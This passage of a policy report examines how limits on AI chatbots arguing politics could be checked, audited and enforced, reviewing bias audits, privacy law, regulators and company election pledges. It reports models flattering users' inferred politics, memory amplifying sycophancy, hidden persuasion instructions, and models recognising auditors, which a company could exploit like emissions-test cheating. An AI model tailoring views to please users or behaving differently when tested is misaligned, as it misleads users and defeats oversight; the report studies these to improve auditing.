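The trial suggested earlier, which would vary the number of overt conversations about the same policy, could fill this gap. If its groups had one, three or ten conversations, each group would need about 1,600 people at the final survey for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between any two groups. That is large but not impractical, since Velez and colleagues randomised 3,160 people and kept 81% of them to the end. Agent-started messages would need a separate trial, because users can ignore a notification, which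 is a very different exposure from joining a conversation.

Suppose studies showed precisely that the third conversation shifted opinion by two more points and the tenth by another half a point. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much change is too much, and whether it matters that the arguments were accurate. The answer could also differ by topic and by user. A cap that protected the few people most attached to their agents might be needlessly strict for everyone else.

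Lawmakers who want to act before such trials could let a regulator set the limit and change it later. JCOTS recommends a review one year after a chatbot law takes effect, using the data companies must report under it. For a contact limit, the regulator could give different limits to randomly chosen groups of users during that year and compare how many opted out, complained or changed their opinions. That would produce better evidence than a single limit for everyone, if companies counted the messages honestly.

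## How compliance could be checked and enforced

For most of the rules discussed so far, the deployer's own software would keep the count, so an inspector would need a way to check it. Limits on messages that the agent starts are the easiest to check. An inspector could open a few dozen accounts, leave them idle and count the political notifications that arrive. A cap on conversations is much harder to check, because it needs a record of what each user has talked about.

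### Counting one person's conversations

The record could be very small. Suppose the limit is three political conversations in any 30 days. When the software labels a conversation political, it saves only the date, then deletes it after 30 days. If three dates are on file, the limit applies.

If the list stays on a user's phone, the company never sees it. But her laptop would keep a separate list, and she could clear either one by reinstalling the app. If the company stores the list with her account, the limit applies across her devices, but she can open a second account and have three more conversations. To prevent that, the company would have to verify every user's identity, which would link legal names to records of political conversations.

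A log that lists only the dates of a user's political conversations is hard to audit. An inspector who finds two dates can't tell whether the user had two such conversations or twelve, unless the company also kept the conversations. The inspector could instead use a test account to hold four scripted conversations about a ballot measure and see whether the limit stops the fourth. This would avoid reading anyone's private messages, but it wouldn't reveal errors in real users' counts.

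Under EU data protection law, a company generally needs a person's explicit consent, or another specific exception, to use data revealing their political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. A list of topics might reveal an opinion, even if three dates may not. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

Some privacy rules could erase the records needed to count a user's conversations. A California Assembly committee's analysis of a chatbot bill describes an "ephemeral mode", in which the operator permanently deletes a user's history and interaction logs within 48 hours. If those logs included the dates of conversations, a 30-day limit would never apply to anyone who spread her conversations out a little.

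If each company counted separately, someone who uses three companies' assistants would have three allowances. Some models can also be run without a provider, and nobody but the user could count those conversations. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek locally, as anyone with suitable hardware can.

In Britain, people who want to stop gambling online can join a register called GAMSTOP, and every licensed gambling site must turn them away. The sites share these people's names but not records of their bets. A similar register could help people who want to limit their own political arguments with AI agents. It would be a poor way to impose a limit on everyone else, and unlicensed services could ignore it.

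Regulators could learn a good deal without tracking individual users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR. Claude read about 250,000 conversations for each research team and answered fixed questions about them, such as whether the assistant had pushed back on the user. The researchers received only totals and descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but it couldn't block unwelcome findings. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and couldn't.

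A regulator could use the same method to ask how often an agent argues for one side. The question would have to allow the answer "not applicable", because Anthropic warns that Claude will otherwise find a problem in every conversation. But each study draws a fresh random sample of conversations, so it can't show how many people return to the same topic every week. A company could publish that separately, as a table of how many users had one, five or thirty political conversations in a month. The table would reveal nothing about any one person as long as every group in it was large.

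### How an outside audit works

A count shows how often an agent discusses politics, but not whether it favours a side. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders can detect hidden persuasion, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

To test an assistant on rent control, auditors would write matched requests, such as one for the best case in favour and one for the best case against. They would also create several user profiles that differ only in their politics, and one that reveals nothing about the user. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they would run every combination dozens of times. Software would record which side, if any, each reply took and how much evidence it gave, and people would check a sample. If the two requests get unequal answers, the assistant probably leans one way. If the profiles get different answers, it is probably adjusting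 to what each user wants to hear. The auditors would save their scripts and repeat the test after every update.

Auditors need many conversations to detect subtle persuasion. In the experiment on stealth persuasion, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor holding similar conversations would need about 87 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. One mention would prove little, since an ordinary assistant sometimes raises the subject too. The auditor also wouldn't know to look for basic income, though asking about jobs and money would bring it up much sooner. But if a company gave its assistant a hidden instruction that applied only to undecided voters in one state, auditors who didn't imitate those voters would find nothing.

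### What audits have found

Companies' tests mostly vary the request and not the user. In November 2025, Anthropic published scores for several models on pairs of opposing political requests. A higher score means that the two sides more often received equally good answers. Fortune (2025) reported 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

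The company ranking the models also makes one of them, but it has published its questions and method, so outsiders can repeat the test. The choice of grader affects the result. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and a GPT model seemed to apply the same grading instructions differently, with Claude giving more weight to whether both sides got answers of similar substance and quality.

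A small test can't confirm a very high score. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a site run by software, says that Anthropic reported 99% for its 5.5 models in October. The site tested two of them on 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and an outside model judged 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. Even a perfect 36 could come from a model with a true rate of about 92%.

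Changing what the user claims to be produces much larger differences. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six models to standard political questionnaires. When the questioner revealed nothing, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 questions that divide Americans by party. The share fell to 14–43% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat moved answers only about an eighth as far, partly because the answers were already closer to Democrats'.

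Timoneda's audit is closer to ordinary use. Scripted users revealed their politics over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The audit covered six systems, five topics and 7,500 conversations. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases) and agreed 94% of the time. A human coder checked 700 of the judgements and was within one point on 78% of them.

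The table shows the results for abortion. Each average is for one group of users, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and covers only answers that took a position.

| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 | 4.1 |
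| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Few answers | Few answers |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | None |

An audit that scored every refusal as a neutral 5 would make most of these systems look centrist. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. All six systems readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which shows that they can follow a user's opinion. Timoneda reasonably concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy.

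DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to answer the direct question, but their earlier replies had leaned towards the user's view, increasingly so with each message. The companion that gradually comes to agree with its user could also do so without ever stating an opinion, so an audit that asked only direct questions would miss it.

Repeating the abortion test also revealed a change between versions of Grok. With refusals scored as 5, the average fell only from 5.10 for Grok 3 in February 2026 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3 in July. But when Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, it averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the users had pressed it. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. A law could require companies to keep old versions available to auditors for a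 year or two.

### Behaviour that appears only after weeks

Timoneda accessed GPT, Claude and Grok through their developer APIs. These leave out some of what shapes responses in the consumer apps, including stored memories and, for Claude, the instructions on political neutrality that Anthropic adds to every conversation on Claude.ai. An audit through an API can therefore miss slant or safeguards in the product people use.

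Memory can make an agent more sycophantic. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models. Rates of sycophancy were up to 40% higher than when the model was given the earlier conversation itself. The memory systems tended to save the user's mistaken belief and drop the correction that followed. The tests covered science, medicine and morality, but a memory system could also save a user's political opinion and drop the counterarguments.

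Auditors can simulate a long relationship by planting memories. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave ChatGPT four statements from each of three invented people, through its memory and custom instructions. ChatGPT's answers to eight later questions matched the politics implied by the statements. *PersistBench* (2026) checks more systematically whether stored details, including a user's political stance, distort answers that should be the same for everyone. Planting memories is quick, but a few sentences can't reproduce everything a user might confide over months.

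A more realistic audit would have software pose as the same users every day. Twenty accounts for each of five political profiles, each having one conversation a day for eight weeks, would produce 5,600 conversations. That is fewer than Timoneda ran, so cost is not the main obstacle. Companies often forbid automated accounts, so a law would have to protect auditors who open them.

The agent might also treat a simulated user differently from a real one. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely author of their questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. There is no sign that the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a company could exploit this ability, much as Volkswagen built diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

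Transcripts donated by real users avoid that problem. EU law already entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and China's companion rules require services to let users copy their chat history. But volunteers may not be typical, and they may remove the conversations that matter most. Auditors could also feed the users' messages to each new version of an agent, much as Velez and colleagues replayed earlier conversations to predict when their assistant would raise basic income. The exchange would stop being fully realistic after the first changed reply, because a real user would have responded to it differently.

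### Documents and the authorities that can demand them

Audits can find a slant but can't establish who intended it. Timoneda could not tell whether xAI had changed Grok's answers deliberately or by accident. For a campaign's chatbot, the instructions and the sponsorship contract would usually show who intended the slant. Logs could show when an agent retrieved a stored detail or started a conversation. A duty to keep every dated version of the general instructions would not reduce users' privacy, because they contain nothing about individual users. Inspectors should therefore ask for these instructions before anyone's chats.

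Companies could also be required to report incidents, such as an employee secretly instructing an assistant to favour a party. From July 2027, chatbot operators in California must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their safety protocols and related incidents, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. The California Senate's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, a committee analysis, describes a bill that would add annual independent audits. Some reporting already happens voluntarily. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But those were attempts by outsiders to misuse Claude, and a company has much less reason to publicise its own slant.

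| Enforcer | Evidence it can obtain | Weakness for political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Instructions, contracts and logs, by legal demand | Usually an elected politician |
| Private claimant | Internal documents, if the case proceeds | Often has to show an injury or loss |
| Election authority | Campaign spending and sponsorship records | Little reach without a campaign |
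| European Commission | Documents from, and access to, general-purpose models | National authorities enforce most chatbot duties |
| Chinese regulators | Safety assessments, then inspections | The state also controls political content |

Attorneys general are the main enforcers of American chatbot laws. They can investigate before anyone sues and obtain documents that a user could not. But voters elect most of them, so an attorney general might have to decide whether a chatbot had been unfair to a political rival. A limit on notifications or a requirement to name sponsors leaves less room for favouritism than a rule about balance.

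Private lawsuits would be a poor way to enforce limits on persuasion because the harm is often hard to show. California lets people sue over a violation that caused them an "injury in fact", and Oregon requires an "ascertainable loss". A parent whose child came to harm can meet such a test, but a voter who changed her mind after forty conversations would struggle to identify a loss. Letting people claim a fixed payment for each undisclosed sponsor would solve this problem, but it could encourage lawsuits over trivial mistakes.

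Election authorities understand campaigns and can compare a chatbot's cost with a party's accounts, but they may be slow or divided. The US Federal Election Commission needs votes from four of its six members to open an investigation, and no more than three members may belong to one party. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, while national authorities in the EU supervise political advertising. A complaint about a party's chatbot built on an American company's model could involve both the Commission and a national authority.

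Latham & Watkins explains that in China a company must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion service, after major technical changes, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the assessments every year and can inspect a company that hasn't done one. App stores must verify the assessment before they list an app, and must act against apps that break the rules. Enforcement through app stores gives a regulator far more leverage than a small fine. Other countries could ask app stores to check for a named sponsor, though a chatbot on a campaign's website would escape that check. Giving a government power to approve political chatbots before launch would be dangerous almost anywhere.

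No authority appears to have punished a company because its chatbot argued politics with the same person too often. Italy fined the maker of Replika, but for breaking data protection law. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and accused nobody of wrongdoing, but they show that a regulator can demand this kind of information without waiting for a lawsuit.

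### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, bans political advertisements on the company's platform, though another passage limits this ban to "this cycle". It also bans the use of OpenAI's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use the products for work that people direct, such as planning, translation and internal briefings. The messaging ban appears to rule out a chatbot that argues with thousands of voters every night, even if it is honest about its sponsor.

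Anthropic's rules focus on deception, and its election tests treated creating campaign content as a legitimate request. Anthropic might therefore accept an openly sponsored campaign chatbot that OpenAI would refuse. Before the midterms, the company tested its models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. In longer simulated attempts to manipulate public opinion, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

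Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* found OpenAI's and Anthropic's election plans notably similar. Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids deceptive claims about democratic processes but doesn't ban campaign messaging as such.

| Commitment or claim | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT carries no political advertisements | Yes, by checking many accounts |
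| Campaigns may not use OpenAI's products for mass messaging | Partly, since a chatbot needn't reveal which model it uses |
| ChatGPT and Claude treat political views fairly | Yes in short conversations, with difficulty over months |
| ChatGPT doesn't hide facts to nudge users | Partly, since an omission doesn't reveal its purpose |
| Election misuse of Claude is rare | No, without access to private conversations |

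The claim about misuse rests on very few cases, since only about five conversations in Anthropic's September sample broke its election rules. After the midterms, Anthropic again reported that misuse was rare. That may well be true, but Anthropic used its own software to determine what counted as misuse.

Break reminders are easy to test if the company states an interval. Character.AI announced in late 2024 that it would notify users after an hour. OpenAI added reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025 without specifying how long a session had to be, so an auditor who saw none after two hours couldn't conclude that OpenAI had failed to do what it said. None of the election policies described here limits how often an agent may argue with one person.

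### Industry efforts to narrow chatbot bills

Technology companies have tried to influence which products chatbot safety laws cover and who can enforce them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in six states. All except Georgia's include an exemption for web applications that could cover Meta's and Google's chatbots. The bills also restrict lawsuits by victims, and the most restrictive allow only the attorney general to enforce them. Business groups have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous claims.

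Companies can use a milder bill against a stricter one, as industry groups did in California. According to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, several groups first opposed both SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children AI companions that could foreseeably harm them. After winning concessions on SB 243, the groups backed it as the alternative to AB 1064. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064.

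Pluribus News reported that TechNet and two other business groups called one California bill "overbroad" and "vague", and said it would burden general-purpose models. These objections have some basis, because a homework assistant doesn't need every safeguard that a virtual girlfriend does. But people discuss politics with general assistants as well as with companions, so copying the web-application exemption into a law on political persuasion could exempt some of the most widely used agents. If the law also ruled out private suits, an attorney general alone would decide whether to act against a chatbot that favoured their own party.
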